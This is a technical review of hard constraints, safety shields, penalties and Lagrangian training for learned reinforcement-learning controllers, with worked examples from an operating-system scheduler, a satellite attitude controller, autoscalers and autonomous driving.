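# Hard constraints and safety shields on learned scheduling and control policies

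## Learned policies and the layer that checks their actions

A learned policy is a rule for choosing actions from observations, with parameters set by training rather than by a programmer. Such policies now place tasks in the queues of a Linux scheduler, turn a small satellite in orbit and drive taxis. Designers often add a safety layer, a mechanism between the policy and the system it controls that can block or change the policy's actions. The safety layer is meant to enforce a requirement, which is a condition that the whole system must meet regardless of what the policy's training rewarded. "No wheel turns faster than 1,500 revolutions per minute" is a requirement. A requirement that must hold at every step of every run, not just on average, is also a hard constraint.

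Much of the interest in learned policies comes from dissatisfaction with hand-written ones. SIGOPS's *LDOS* describes a plan by researchers from four American universities to build an operating system around learned policies. It points out that Linux still schedules processors with an algorithm first proposed in 1995. Fixed rules that old rely on assumptions about workloads that no longer hold, and operators compensate by buying so much spare capacity that utilisation in public clouds can fall as low as 10%.

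### A scheduler as a decision process

The usual model for such a problem is a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines it by five components: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $P(s'|s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The process is called "Markov" because the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

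*Rethinking Provenance Completeness with a Learning-Based Linux Scheduler* (Mao, Ujcich and Ma, 2025) presents Aegis, a scheduler built to protect security logs. A logging program records the requests that other programs make to the kernel, the core of the operating system, so that investigators can later reconstruct an attack. An attacker can hide by flooding the machine with such requests until the log's buffer overflows and the incriminating entries are lost. A scheduler can prevent this by delaying the tasks responsible until the logger catches up.

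In Aegis, the state is eleven numbers about a task and the logger, including how much processor time the task has used, how often it gives up the processor, how many events it generates, and how much room the buffer has. An action puts the task into one of four queues. The policy is a small neural network with eleven inputs, 256 hidden units and four outputs, one per queue. Each output estimates the future reward from choosing that queue, and the scheduler picks the queue with the highest estimate. The next state comes from running the machine, not from a written transition function.

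The reward is a single number that scores each step:

$$r = -\frac{E^d}{E} + \frac{C_t}{C_t + C_{t+1} + 1}$$

Here $E$ is the number of events in a cycle, $E^d$ is the number that the logger dropped, and $C_t$ and $C_{t+1}$ count idle processor slices before the task's current and next turns. The first term is 0 when the log is complete and −1 when every event is lost. The second grows as idle time shrinks. Mao and colleagues expect training to eliminate lost events before it improves throughput, but the sum can still rise when events are lost if idle time falls enough. Dropping a tenth of the events lowers the sum by 0.1, while halving idleness from ten slices to five raises it by about 0.15.

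A policy should also look beyond the next step, which is the job of the discount factor. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of all later rewards, each weighted by how far off it lies:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward for the action the policy takes in state $s$, $r_1$ is the reward for the next action, and so on.

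Aegis uses $\gamma = 0.9$, so a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one.

Reinforcement learning sets the policy's parameters by trial and error. The policy acts, sometimes at random so that it tries actions it would otherwise avoid, and the training program records each state, action, reward and next state. A deep Q-network, the method behind Aegis, is trained by comparing the network's value estimate for the chosen action with the reward received plus the discounted estimated value of the best action in the next state. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference, using random samples of the record. Other algorithms choose actions without value estimates, and their training directly raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. With either approach, a condition can affect the policy only if it affects the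 reward or which actions are available.

Some learned controllers instead combine a trained model that predicts outcomes, such as the energy a data centre will use at given cooling settings, with a search procedure that tries many settings on the model and picks the one with the best prediction. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), such models guided data centre configuration before reinforcement learning was used in the cooling plant. Press coverage can easily blur this distinction, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's well-known cooling controller as confirmed reinforcement learning. The distinction matters less for a safety layer, which can inspect the proposed action in either design.

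### Propose, check, substitute

In each turn of the loop, sensors measure the state and the policy proposes an action. The safety layer tests the action against a rule, often using a model that predicts the action's effects. The layer sends the action to the system unchanged if it passes and sends a substitute if it fails. The system then moves to a new state and the loop repeats. An override occurs whenever the layer changes or rejects the policy's action.

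The layer needs a model to check requirements about an action's later effects, but not requirements about the action itself. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes live experiments, published in 2022, in which a policy controlled the cooling of two commercial buildings by choosing twelve set points and switching equipment on or off. Some constraints applied to the action itself, such as the permitted range of a set point, and the designers could guarantee those by construction. Others applied to later sensor readings, such as the temperature some time after the change. A controller can only predict those readings, so any check on them is only as reliable as the prediction.

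Ramadge and Wonham described this arrangement in 1987 in their theory of supervisory control, in which a high-level controller watches a process and disables certain actions of the controllers below it. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, places today's shields in that framework, with the learned policy as the lower-level controller. Shields are safety layers that engineers compute from a formal specification and a model of the system. Computer scientists first built them in 2015 for reactive systems, which are programs that respond continuously to inputs, and began applying them to reinforcement learning in 2018. Operating-system security uses a similar mechanism, the reference monitor, which intercepts every attempt by a program to reach a file or device and enforces the access policy. These mechanisms don't depend on how the component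 underneath chooses the actions it proposes, so they carry over to neural networks with little change.

### Where a rule can act

A rule can apply before the policy chooses an action, to the action it has chosen, to the policy as a whole, or to the range in which the policy may operate. A recent satellite experiment used the last three kinds.

*LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reports the first learned attitude controller to work in orbit. On 30 October 2025, a neural network turned InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite, to a commanded orientation. Once a second, it computed a torque for each of three reaction wheels, small flywheels that turn the satellite one way by speeding up the other way. The network had trained entirely in simulation, where the wheels could reach 16,400 revolutions per minute. Before the first test, the operators lowered the limits to 1,000 for two of the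 wheels and 500 for the third, and the flight software clipped whatever exceeded them. This rule restricts the policy's chosen actions but leaves the policy to steer. Although the network had not trained with these tighter limits, the satellite settled to within one degree of its target after 114 seconds.

The satellite also carried what Djebko and colleagues call a Safety Cage. A monitoring module ran in parallel with the control loop and compared telemetry with preset limits. If the satellite rotated faster than 20 degrees per second about any axis, the module would switch the network off and leave the actuators idle until an operator reset the system. This rule therefore applied to the policy as a whole. Doing nothing is an acceptable substitute here because InnoCube's solar panels collect enough power even while it tumbles. A car in traffic has no such idle state, so its designers need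 a fallback policy, which is a simpler, trusted controller that takes over. Control engineers call one family of such designs Simplex.

Finally, no experiment could last longer than 15 minutes. Limits like this restrict the policy's range, whether in time, equipment, or how much of the decision it makes. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for the liquid cooling of supercomputers, sets out a staged path to production, starting with a "shadow mode" in which the policy reads live sensor data and computes decisions, but the software only logs them for comparison with the existing controller's. *Learning to Score* (2026) limits its policy to adjusting the weights in the scoring functions of a cluster scheduler already in service, and the scheduler still assigns jobs to machines.

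Rules that apply before the policy chooses an action suit problems with a finite list of actions. An action mask removes the forbidden actions from the list, and the policy chooses from the rest. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls this pre-shielding, in contrast to post-shielding, where the layer replaces the policy's choice if necessary. Several standard training algorithms accept a list of forbidden actions as an extra input, so a mask is often simple to add. Factory scheduling also uses masks. *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a learned dispatching rule that chooses only among eligible operations, so the resulting schedule respects the order of operations and the capacity of machines, provided that the eligibility test includes those conditions.

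Some evidence from cooling supports overwriting a policy's actions after it chooses them. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* describes a controller that first imitated existing control and then had its actions corrected. It broke temperature limits far less often than a policy that was only penalized in its reward for doing so. Because the two differed in both imitation and correction, the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the correction layer.

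### Learned policies at work

Aegis, too, has a fixed part. Three of its four queues carry a waiting time, and a task in one of them can run only once that time has passed since the queue last ran, whatever the network's estimates. With waiting times of 2, 4 and 8 time slots, for example, the three queues get 50%, 25% and 12.5% of the processor when all are busy, and the unrestricted queue gets the remainder. Mao and colleagues prove that the slowest restricted queue runs again within

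$$t_N < \frac{s \cdot N \cdot \hat{t}_N}{\hat{t}_2}$$

where $s$ is the length of a time slice, $N$ the number of queues, and $\hat{t}_N$ and $\hat{t}_2$ the longest and shortest waiting times. The network's parameters appear nowhere in the bound, so bad training cannot break it.

Aegis's other property follows from its structure, but the evidence that it keeps a complete log comes from tests. In a test that scanned a large directory with many parallel processes, Linux's default scheduler lost 39% of the events and two alternatives lost more than 98%, while Aegis lost none. In the heaviest tests with the same logger, however, the average running time was 49% longer under Aegis than under the default scheduler. The log's completeness also depends on the network putting tasks into the right queues. When Mao and colleagues retrained the network without the inputs that describe the logger, Aegis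 kept every event under the training load of 50 parallel workers but failed to do so with 288.

Waymo runs the largest system of this kind on public roads that has a published description. The company trains its driving model by reinforcement learning in simulation, and *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard validation layer that verifies each trajectory the model generates. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says this layer is "AI-based" and tests trajectories against physical limits and traffic law. The limits may be fixed, but part of the layer that checks trajectories against them is also learned, so the usual argument that the checker is simpler than what it checks does not automatically apply. Neither post reports how often the layer intervenes.

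Self-driving companies disagree about whether they need such a design. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing single networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that pure systems of this type did not meet Waymo's safety bar at its scale (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Axios notes that Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but Waymo also has driven more driverless miles than anyone who disputes it.

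Factories appear to be more cautious in routine use. Liu and colleagues found four documented cases of scheduling systems with a learned component in sustained operation, including photolithography in chip-making and assembly planning at Lenovo. The Lenovo system covers 43 production lines, and human planners review and modify its schedules. In the representative systems they examined closely, Liu and colleagues found no direct evidence of an independent program that checks the finished schedule. The schedules were feasible because of how the system built them, or because a conventional optimiser completed them.

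A designer can also leave the layer out. In *Massively GPU Accelerated Reinforcement Learning with Constraints for Autonomous Spacecraft Docking*, Arora, Lima and Olivares-Mendez (2026) trained a policy for simulated docking under seventeen operational limits. They enforced the limits only during training, by ending runs early with a probability that depended on the size of the violation. The result is a single network with no supervisory monitor. It docked in 78.7% of episodes. A classical controller docked every time but broke limits on 33.1% of steps, and the learned policy's overall violation rate was a third of the classical controller's. The limits are still not hard constraints, because nothing on board would stop the remaining violations.

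## Why designers add fixed rules to a policy that was trained

Arora and colleagues built the limits for spacecraft docking into the training and added no monitor to the finished network. This is simpler than adding a safety layer, so designers need a reason to add one. The four main arguments are that training maximises an average, that training data have gaps, that a short rule is easier to verify than a large network, and that people can take responsibility for a rule and change it. Each argument faces objections that are valid for some systems.

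### An average is not a limit

Reinforcement learning maximises expected return, the average over possible runs, while a hard constraint must hold in every run. Better training alone is not enough, because even a perfectly trained policy will break a constraint if doing so raises its average return. Kushwaha and colleagues note that designers often enforce such constraints from outside the policy.

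Suppose that one action gains 0.01 more per step than its safe alternative, but carries a one-in-a-million chance of an accident that costs 1,000. Its expected advantage is

$$0.01 - 10^{-6} \times 1000 = 0.009$$

Taking the risk has a positive expected return, so a policy that maximises expected return takes it every time. Over a million steps, the policy gains 10,000 and loses 1,000 to accidents on average. The chance of at least one accident over those steps is $1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}$, or about 63%. A controller that acts once a second takes a million steps in less than twelve days.

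The penalty of 1,000 may have been too low. With any penalty above 10,000, the same policy would choose the safe action. More generally, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safe Value Functions* that, under certain conditions, some finite penalty for failure makes the optimal policy safe, and any larger penalty does too.

The difficulty is finding that penalty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) analyses a system without randomness in which an unsafe action leads to failure within at most $H$ steps, after which the policy receives $-C$ at every step forever. Until then it earns at most $r_{\max}$ per step. A safe action lets it earn at least $r_{\min}$ per step indefinitely. Comparing the two discounted totals shows that the safe action is always better if

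$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and the discount factor of 0.9 that Aegis uses, the penalty $C$ must exceed about 1.9 if failure comes within 10 steps, 193 if it comes within 50, and 37,600 if it comes within 100. Designers rarely know this number of steps, $H$, and Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that the minimum penalty is often impossible to compute. Randomness in the policy weakens the result further. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) finds that when policies earn extra reward for varying their actions, a large enough penalty pushes their risk of failure below any chosen level above zero, but not to zero.

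A very large penalty does not guarantee that a trained policy will be safe, because the theorem of Massiani and colleagues concerns the optimal policy and training finds only an approximation. Large penalties can also make training updates noisier and the resulting policy too cautious, according to *CSPO* (2026). *FAITH* (2026) adds that safety and performance compete within the same optimisation, so an update that improves one can worsen the other.

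In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) measured the trade-off between safety and tracking accuracy on a simulated vehicle. The vehicle had to stay within 1.8 metres of the centre of its lane while following a path that swung out to 2.5 metres. With a low penalty, only 1.8% of 10,000 test episodes were safe. With a high penalty, all of them were safe, but the typical sideways error rose from 0.53 to 1.11 metres. Even with no failures in 10,000 episodes, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence.

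A penalty also has no effect unless the accident occurs during training. If a risky action causes an accident one time in a million, the accident will occur in only about 5% of 50,000-step training runs, even if the policy takes that action at every step. A designer who knows about the accident can make the simulator produce it more often. A better reward therefore works well when failures are easy to simulate, they soon follow the action that causes them, and the operator can accept a small remaining risk. It works poorly for rare accidents that nobody thought to simulate.

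### Training data have gaps

The second argument for fixed rules is that they still apply in conditions the policy was not trained on. A network outputs an action for any input, but good results in training are weak evidence of how well it will act on inputs unlike its training data. Deployed systems do meet new conditions, and a fixed rule should protect the system there, where the policy is least reliable. That last inference is the weakest part of the argument, because a rule can also depend on assumptions that may not hold in new conditions.

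Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*, tested autoscalers, programs that decide how many copies of an online service to run. Every 15 simulated seconds, the learned policy received six measurements, such as processor use and request rate, and could add or remove up to two copies, keeping the total between one and ten. The reward subtracted 0.01 for each copy and 1 for each step on which responses were too slow or more than 5% of requests failed. Training lasted 50,000 steps on a load that wandered between 30 and 250 requests a minute. They then ran the policies, without retraining, on five other kinds of load. They repeated everything with five random seeds and compared the results with a standard hand-written rule that adjusts the number of copies to keep processor use near 70%.

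The table gives the average number of violations for policies trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm.

| Load | Learned policy (PPO) | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk (the training load) | 12.6 | 10.8 |
| Constant, periodic or steadily rising | 0 | 0 |
| Random bursts | 13.7 | 30.0 |
| One sudden tripling | 19.1 | 15.0 |

Zhang and colleagues' results only weakly support their conclusion that the learned policy failed to extrapolate to bursts and spikes. The policy did almost as badly on its training load as on the bursts, and results varied more between seeds than between these three loads. The violation counts are useful only for comparison, since the paper describes runs of 240 steps but lists up to 989 violations for one algorithm.

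The experiment gives no reason to expect a fixed rule to do better than a learned policy merely because it is fixed. The hand-written rule had no training data to overfit, yet on random bursts it broke the limits more than twice as often as the learned policy. It reacts to processor use, so it adds copies only after a burst has begun. However, the learned policy cost 24% more on bursts.

Aegis shows a gap more clearly, because the version without inputs about the logger lost events once the load grew far beyond the one in training. Other schedulers have coped better with new loads. *(Near-)Pareto-Optimal Synthesized OS-Level Scheduling for Serverless Systems* (2026) reports that learned schedulers stayed within their intended operating region on unseen periods of the cloud trace they were trained on, including other times of day and other days. However, a single trace contains mostly the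 ordinary variation of one service. *REACH* (2025) describes a learned scheduler for graphics processors that completed 62% of tasks on the kind of load it had trained on and 50% on a bursty one. The drop was moderate, and part of it may reflect that bursts are hard for any scheduler.

These results support the objection that broader training can fill the gaps, at least for conditions that designers can name and simulate. For example, a policy trained on a mixture of loads would probably handle bursts better than one trained on a random walk. Broader training can't help with conditions that nobody anticipated, and a fixed rule helps there only if its validity doesn't depend on the load. The waiting times in Aegis bound a queue's delay under any workload, whereas a target of 70% processor use works only when the remaining 30% can absorb whatever arrives before the next adjustment.

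Some designers split the work between a learned policy and a conventional solver. *Hybrid Learning and Optimization-Based Dynamic Scheduling for DL Workloads* (2025) warns that a policy that does well in steady periods may fail under sudden congestion. In its design, reinforcement learning sets job priorities and a conventional solver allocates the processors. A bad priority can then delay a job, but it cannot put two jobs on one processor if the solver's constraints forbid it.

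### A short rule is easier to verify

Testing covers some inputs and verification covers all of them. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the standard definition: for a network $\Phi$, a set of inputs $X$ and a set of unsafe outputs $S$, a verifier tries to prove that

$$\text{for every } x \in X,\quad \Phi(x) \notin S$$

A typical verifier starts with a range for each input and computes, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain each unit's value. If the final range includes no unsafe output, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the network may be unsafe or the ranges may be too loose, so the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and checks each one.

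Verifying a trained network is hard because there can be so many cases to check. In the most common kind of network, each hidden unit either passes on its input or outputs zero, so 300 units allow up to $2^{300}$ combinations. The general problem is NP-hard, and no known method solves every instance in time polynomial in the network's size. Verifiers for large networks are therefore usually incomplete, meaning that what they prove is true but they sometimes reach no answer.

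Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding an input that broke it. The table shows its results on five groups of problems.

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
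|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | Limits hold throughout a bounded state space | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision advisories | 13,000 | Correct advice over ranges of five inputs | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Database and video-streaming functions | 33,000–37 million | Bounded error; larger inputs give larger outputs | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium-sized image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label after small changes to one image | 127 | 33 | 40 |
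| A large image classifier | 138 million | Same label after small changes to one image | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The tool settled every problem on the largest network, so size alone is not the limit. But those problems concerned only small changes to the pixels of chosen images. A safety layer usually needs a claim about every state the system might reach, and the problems of that kind used networks with at most 4,000 parameters and six state variables. The networks in the database and streaming problems also had to be simplified to suit the tools. Ladner and colleagues still call neural-network verification an open problem.

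Proving that a rule keeps wheel speeds below a limit doesn't require analyzing the trained network, and neither does proving the bound on waiting times in Aegis. These proofs also remain valid after retraining, whereas a proof about the network itself no longer applies once its parameters change.

For small policies, though, designers can realistically verify the policy itself instead. The aircraft advisories come from networks with 300 hidden units, and verifying some properties once took days. Three tools now settle all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem, so designers could repeat the check after every round of training. According to SIGOPS, the LDOS researchers go further and use verifiers during training to give feedback to learned controllers for network congestion and cloud services, but the project's aims also include monitors that check policies in operation.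 A quarter of the aircraft problems ended with a counterexample. Designers can learn from a counterexample that the policy needs work, but finding one doesn't stop the policy from taking a bad action in the meantime.

Verifying Aegis's network directly would not be enough to prove that the log will be complete. The network has only about 4,100 parameters, so size should be no obstacle. A verifier could try to prove that the network never gives the unrestricted queue to a task that generates many events while the log's buffer is nearly full. But whether the log is complete also depends on the machine, and Aegis has no written model of the machine's behaviour. The driving models behind autonomous cars are harder to verify because they are large and no complete model of traffic exists.

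### Constraints inside the network

Another way to avoid a separate layer is to design the network so that it cannot output a forbidden action. As with the building controls, limits on the action itself are easy to enforce, because a final function can map any number into the permitted range, whatever the network's parameters are.

Limits on later states are harder. Yun and colleagues add a last layer to the network that replaces its raw output $\pi(x)$ in state $x$ with the nearest allowed action:

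$$u = \arg\min_{v \in K(x)} \lVert v - \pi(x) \rVert^2$$

The set of allowed actions, $K(x)$, is designed so that after any action in it, a backup controller can still bring the vehicle back to a small region where a simple controller is proven to keep it safe. Training runs through the layer that restricts actions to $K(x)$, so the network learns under that restriction.

On the lane-keeping task, the design was safe in all 10,000 episodes and had a typical sideways error of 0.53 metres, half that of the high-penalty policy. Yun and colleagues also simulated a small four-rotor aircraft tracking a vertical loop that peaked at 3.5 metres, with a ceiling set at 3 metres. The high-penalty policy stayed below the ceiling in 99.9% of episodes. The new design stayed below it in every episode, with about half the position error, and took 0.62 milliseconds per decision on a graphics processor.

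When Yun and colleagues removed the last layer after training, no episode was safe, because the network had not learned to stay under the ceiling. Their theorem holds for any network placed in front of the layer, trained or not. The design is a strong objection to *separate* safety layers but hardly one to fixed rules, since the guarantee still comes from a fixed computation that designers can analyse without the network.

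The guarantee also holds only if the vehicle starts in a state from which the backup controller can recover, and if the vehicle's dynamics are known and free of randomness. Robots and aircraft can come close to meeting the second condition, but cloud services and shared computers generally can't, because other people's jobs arrive unpredictably. Where a separate layer is practical, engineers can also run it on different hardware, so that a crash in the policy's software doesn't stop the check.

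All of this depends on the rule being short, and a check that uses a large predictive model or, as at Waymo, a trained component is not short.

### People can own and change a rule

Fourth, fixed rules are easier for an organisation to manage. Someone can be responsible for a rule's numerical limit, change it in an afternoon and explain it to an inspector. A trained policy has no single parameter that corresponds to "stay below 20 degrees per second".

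Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make a related case for using constraints in neural network training. A stated limit is a claim that is true or false, so others can check and contest it, and anyone who relaxes it makes a visible change. With a penalty weight instead, an engineer can weaken the requirement by lowering the weight, and the change looks like routine tuning. This point about accountability also applies to external layers.

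Penalties also make requirements harder to change. In one example that Ramirez and colleagues reproduce, engineers had to train a network seven times to find a penalty weight that made it use about half of its parameters. A different target could require another search. A new fixed limit takes effect at once. The operators of the InnoCube satellite tightened its wheel-speed limits before the first test without retraining the network, and the satellite still reached its target. However, a policy trained under the old limits may perform badly under new ones.

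Fixed rules may also make it easier to satisfy regulators, which is a plausible reason to add them but a less distinctive one. Standards such as ISO 10218 govern the physical safety of industrial robots, and a fixed limit is easy to compare with a written standard. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) separates formal guarantees from statistical and empirical evidence. A proof about a rule is a formal guarantee, while 10,000 clean test episodes are statistical or empirical evidence. But networks can have formal guarantees too. In aviation, safety-critical functions need high-assurance verification for approval. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate how long aircraft parts will last to the verification competition, and seven tools settled all 62 problems based on them. A small verified network could therefore give a regulator the same kind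 of evidence as a rule.

The more serious objection is that rules stay in place after the reasons for them have gone. SIGOPS gives examples from Linux, where policies built on outdated assumptions can leave processor cores idle while tasks wait, or spend seconds preparing large blocks of memory that bring no benefit. Linux has active maintainers, so having an owner evidently does not ensure that anyone revisits a rule. A safety layer can bring back the same problem. If a cloud operator adds a learned scheduler to raise utilisation but forbids it to fill any server beyond an old threshold, that threshold limits how much the scheduler can raise utilisation.

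*Learning to Score* cites concerns about the safety of learned agents in production as a reason to tune the existing cluster scheduler instead of replacing it. The operator keeps a system that its engineers understand and accepts any old assumptions in its scoring functions.

The objection is strongest against rules that contain a forecast, such as how much spare capacity a server needs, because workloads change faster than people review thresholds. Operating systems and clouds have many such rules, and overly cautious ones waste hardware every day without causing an incident that would prompt a review. The objection is much weaker against a limit set by physics, such as the speed at which a wheel fails, which changes only when someone replaces the wheel. InnoCube's flight limits fall in between. They were sensible for a first test, but would become outdated if the operators kept them after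 many successful tests.

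## Hard constraints, penalties and budgets

A requirement such as "the server must not exceed its capacity" does not specify how much an occasional overload matters. Designers may want to prevent every overload, limit the share of runs that have one, limit the average number of overloads, or just penalize each one. These goals are mathematically different, and only the first is a hard constraint.

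### Four meanings of a limit

Suppose that a run lasts $T = 100$ steps and that the cost $c_t$ is 1 if the server is over capacity at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The hard constraint is

$$\mathbb{P}[c_t = 0] = 1 \quad \text{for every step } t$$

A chance constraint limits the probability that a run contains any overload at all:

$$\mathbb{P}[c_t = 1 \text{ for some } t] \le \delta$$

A limit on expected total cost applies to the average number of overloads per run:

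$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} c_t\right] \le d$$

A Markov decision process with this kind of limit is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. A penalty sets no limit. It subtracts $\lambda$ from the reward for each overload, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} (r_t - \lambda c_t)\right]$$

The table compares the four conditions, with $\delta = 0.01$ and $d = 1$. Each row describes a pattern over many runs, because a single run can break only the hard constraint.

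| Pattern | Hard constraint | Chance constraint | Expected total | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run in 100 has an overload at every step, the others have none | Forbids | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Every run has exactly one overload | Forbids | Forbids | Permits | Permits |
| Every run has an overload at every step | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Permits |

The penalty permits all three patterns, but the trained policy will follow them only if the overloads earn more than they cost.

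The order of strictness in the table depends on the numbers. The probability of any overload and the expected number of overloads are related by

$$\mathbb{P}[\text{any overload}] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\text{number of overloads}] \;\le\; T \cdot \mathbb{P}[\text{any overload}]$$

The right-hand inequality makes the expected-total limit the looser of the two when $d = 1$, and the left-hand inequality makes it the stricter when $d = 0.01$. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses the left-hand inequality to replace a chance constraint, which is hard to train for directly, with a limit on an expected total. The replacement is safe but can be far too strict. The pattern in the first row of the table meets the chance constraint, yet its expected total is 100 times the replacement limit.

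A limit can apply at every step and still not be a hard constraint. If an overload has a cost of 1 and the expected cost at each step must be at most 0.01, a policy that is safe at 99% of steps can still overload the server once in every 100-step run, at a step chosen uniformly at random. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces the chance constraint with a limit on the probability of being unsafe, averaged over the steps. It notes that meeting this limit is necessary for safety but not sufficient.

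Discounting weakens a limit on expected total cost further. Researchers usually discount costs as they do rewards, and with a discount factor of 0.9, an overload at step 50 counts as only 0.005 of an overload. This changes the requirement itself, whereas discounting rewards makes a policy somewhat short-sighted.

### How Lagrangian training works

The limit on expected total cost is the standard form in research on safe reinforcement learning, largely because costs then add up in the same way as rewards. Ordinary training can therefore handle them with one extra number, the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which acts as a price on each unit of cost. Unlike a fixed penalty, the price changes during training. Kushwaha and colleagues describe a procedure that amounts to the following loop:

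1. Run the current policy many times and record the rewards and costs.
2. Estimate the average total cost per run, $J_c$.
3. Adjust the policy's parameters to increase the average total of $r - \lambda c$.
4. Update the price by the rule $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda + \beta (J_c - d))$, where $\beta$ is a small step size.
5. Repeat until the policy and the price settle.

If the limit is one overload per run, the current average is four and $\beta$ is 0.1, the penalty weight rises by 0.3. The weight starts to fall once the average drops below one.

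The Lagrange multiplier responds only to the average number of overloads per run. Suppose the limit is an average of one. If 99 runs have no overloads and the hundredth has 100, the average is exactly one and the multiplier doesn't change. The trained policy also doesn't keep a running count of overloads that could make it stop during a bad run. Lagrangian training can therefore work as intended and still produce a policy that sometimes violates the requirement badly.

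Violations are also common during training. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain why in terms of control engineering. The penalty weight (the Lagrange multiplier) is a running sum of past excesses, so it keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is falling fast. By the time the cost reaches the limit, the weight is too high and the policy becomes too cautious. The weight then falls too far, and violations return. Stooke and colleagues reduced these swings by making the weight also respond to the current excess and to how fast it is changing.

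Their remedy adds settings that need tuning. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a set of benchmark tasks for safe reinforcement learning, warns that the penalty weight oscillates if it responds too strongly to the current excess over the limit and adapts slowly if it responds too weakly. A high starting weight makes early training safer but can stop the policy from learning the task. Researchers were still working on the oscillations when *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposed another controller for the weight and tested it in simulation.

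Another approach, constrained policy optimisation, restricts each update so that the estimated cost stays within the limit and the policy changes only slightly. Kushwaha and colleagues give its guarantee as

$$J_c \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\kappa}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\kappa$ limits the size of the update and $\epsilon$ is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's choice of action changes the expected future cost. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\kappa = 0.01$, the cost may exceed the limit by up to $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. The total discounted cost can never exceed 100 if each step costs at most 1, so the guarantee is empty unless $\epsilon$ is below about 0.07.

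A policy can also be trained to satisfy a chance constraint directly. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) score each run 1 if it stays safe throughout and 0 otherwise, then estimate how the policy's parameters affect the average score. They prove that, with enough runs per update, the policy will, with high probability, stay close to the permitted risk throughout training.

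For a tolerance of 0.01 and 90% confidence over 100 updates, the part of Mestres and colleagues' bound that concerns the estimated risk requires about 166,000 runs per update. The part that concerns its gradient also grows with the number of parameters. They used the method to train policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone, but acknowledge that their practical version does not meet all the assumptions of the theory. Even a version that met them all would limit only the share of unsafe runs.

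### When a penalty is enough

The theorem that a large enough penalty makes the optimal policy safe applies only when no failures are allowed. Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which the policy makes one choice. It can stay in a safe state and earn nothing, or take an unsafe action that earns a reward of 1 and leads to failure. The discount factor is 0.1, and the discounted risk of failure must not exceed 0.01. If the policy takes the unsafe action with probability $\theta$, its discounted risk is $0.1\,\theta$, so the best permitted policy has $\theta = 0.1$. This policy fails in 10% of runs, although the limit looks like 1%, because discounting multiplies the risk of a failure one step ahead by 0.1.

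With a penalty $p$ for failure, training instead maximises

$$0.1\,\theta\,(1 - 0.1\,p)$$

If $p$ is below 10, the best choice is $\theta = 1$, and the policy always fails. If $p$ is above 10, the best choice is $\theta = 0$, and the policy takes none of the risk the designer was willing to accept. At exactly 10, every value of $\theta$ scores the same, so nothing steers training toward $\theta = 0.1$. Lagrangian training has a related problem, because a policy that responded perfectly to each new value of $p$ would switch between always failing and never failing as $p$ crossed 10.

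The shape of the penalty also matters. *CSPO* points out that smooth penalties, such as the square of the excess, usually enforce a constraint exactly only as their weight goes to infinity. Suppose that a scheduler gains $x$ by exceeding capacity by $x$. With a penalty of $\rho x^2$, its best choice is $x = 1/(2\rho)$, which shrinks as $\rho$ grows but never reaches zero, because the penalty for a small enough violation is always less than the gain. A penalty of $\rho x$ makes zero the best choice for any $\rho$ above 1.

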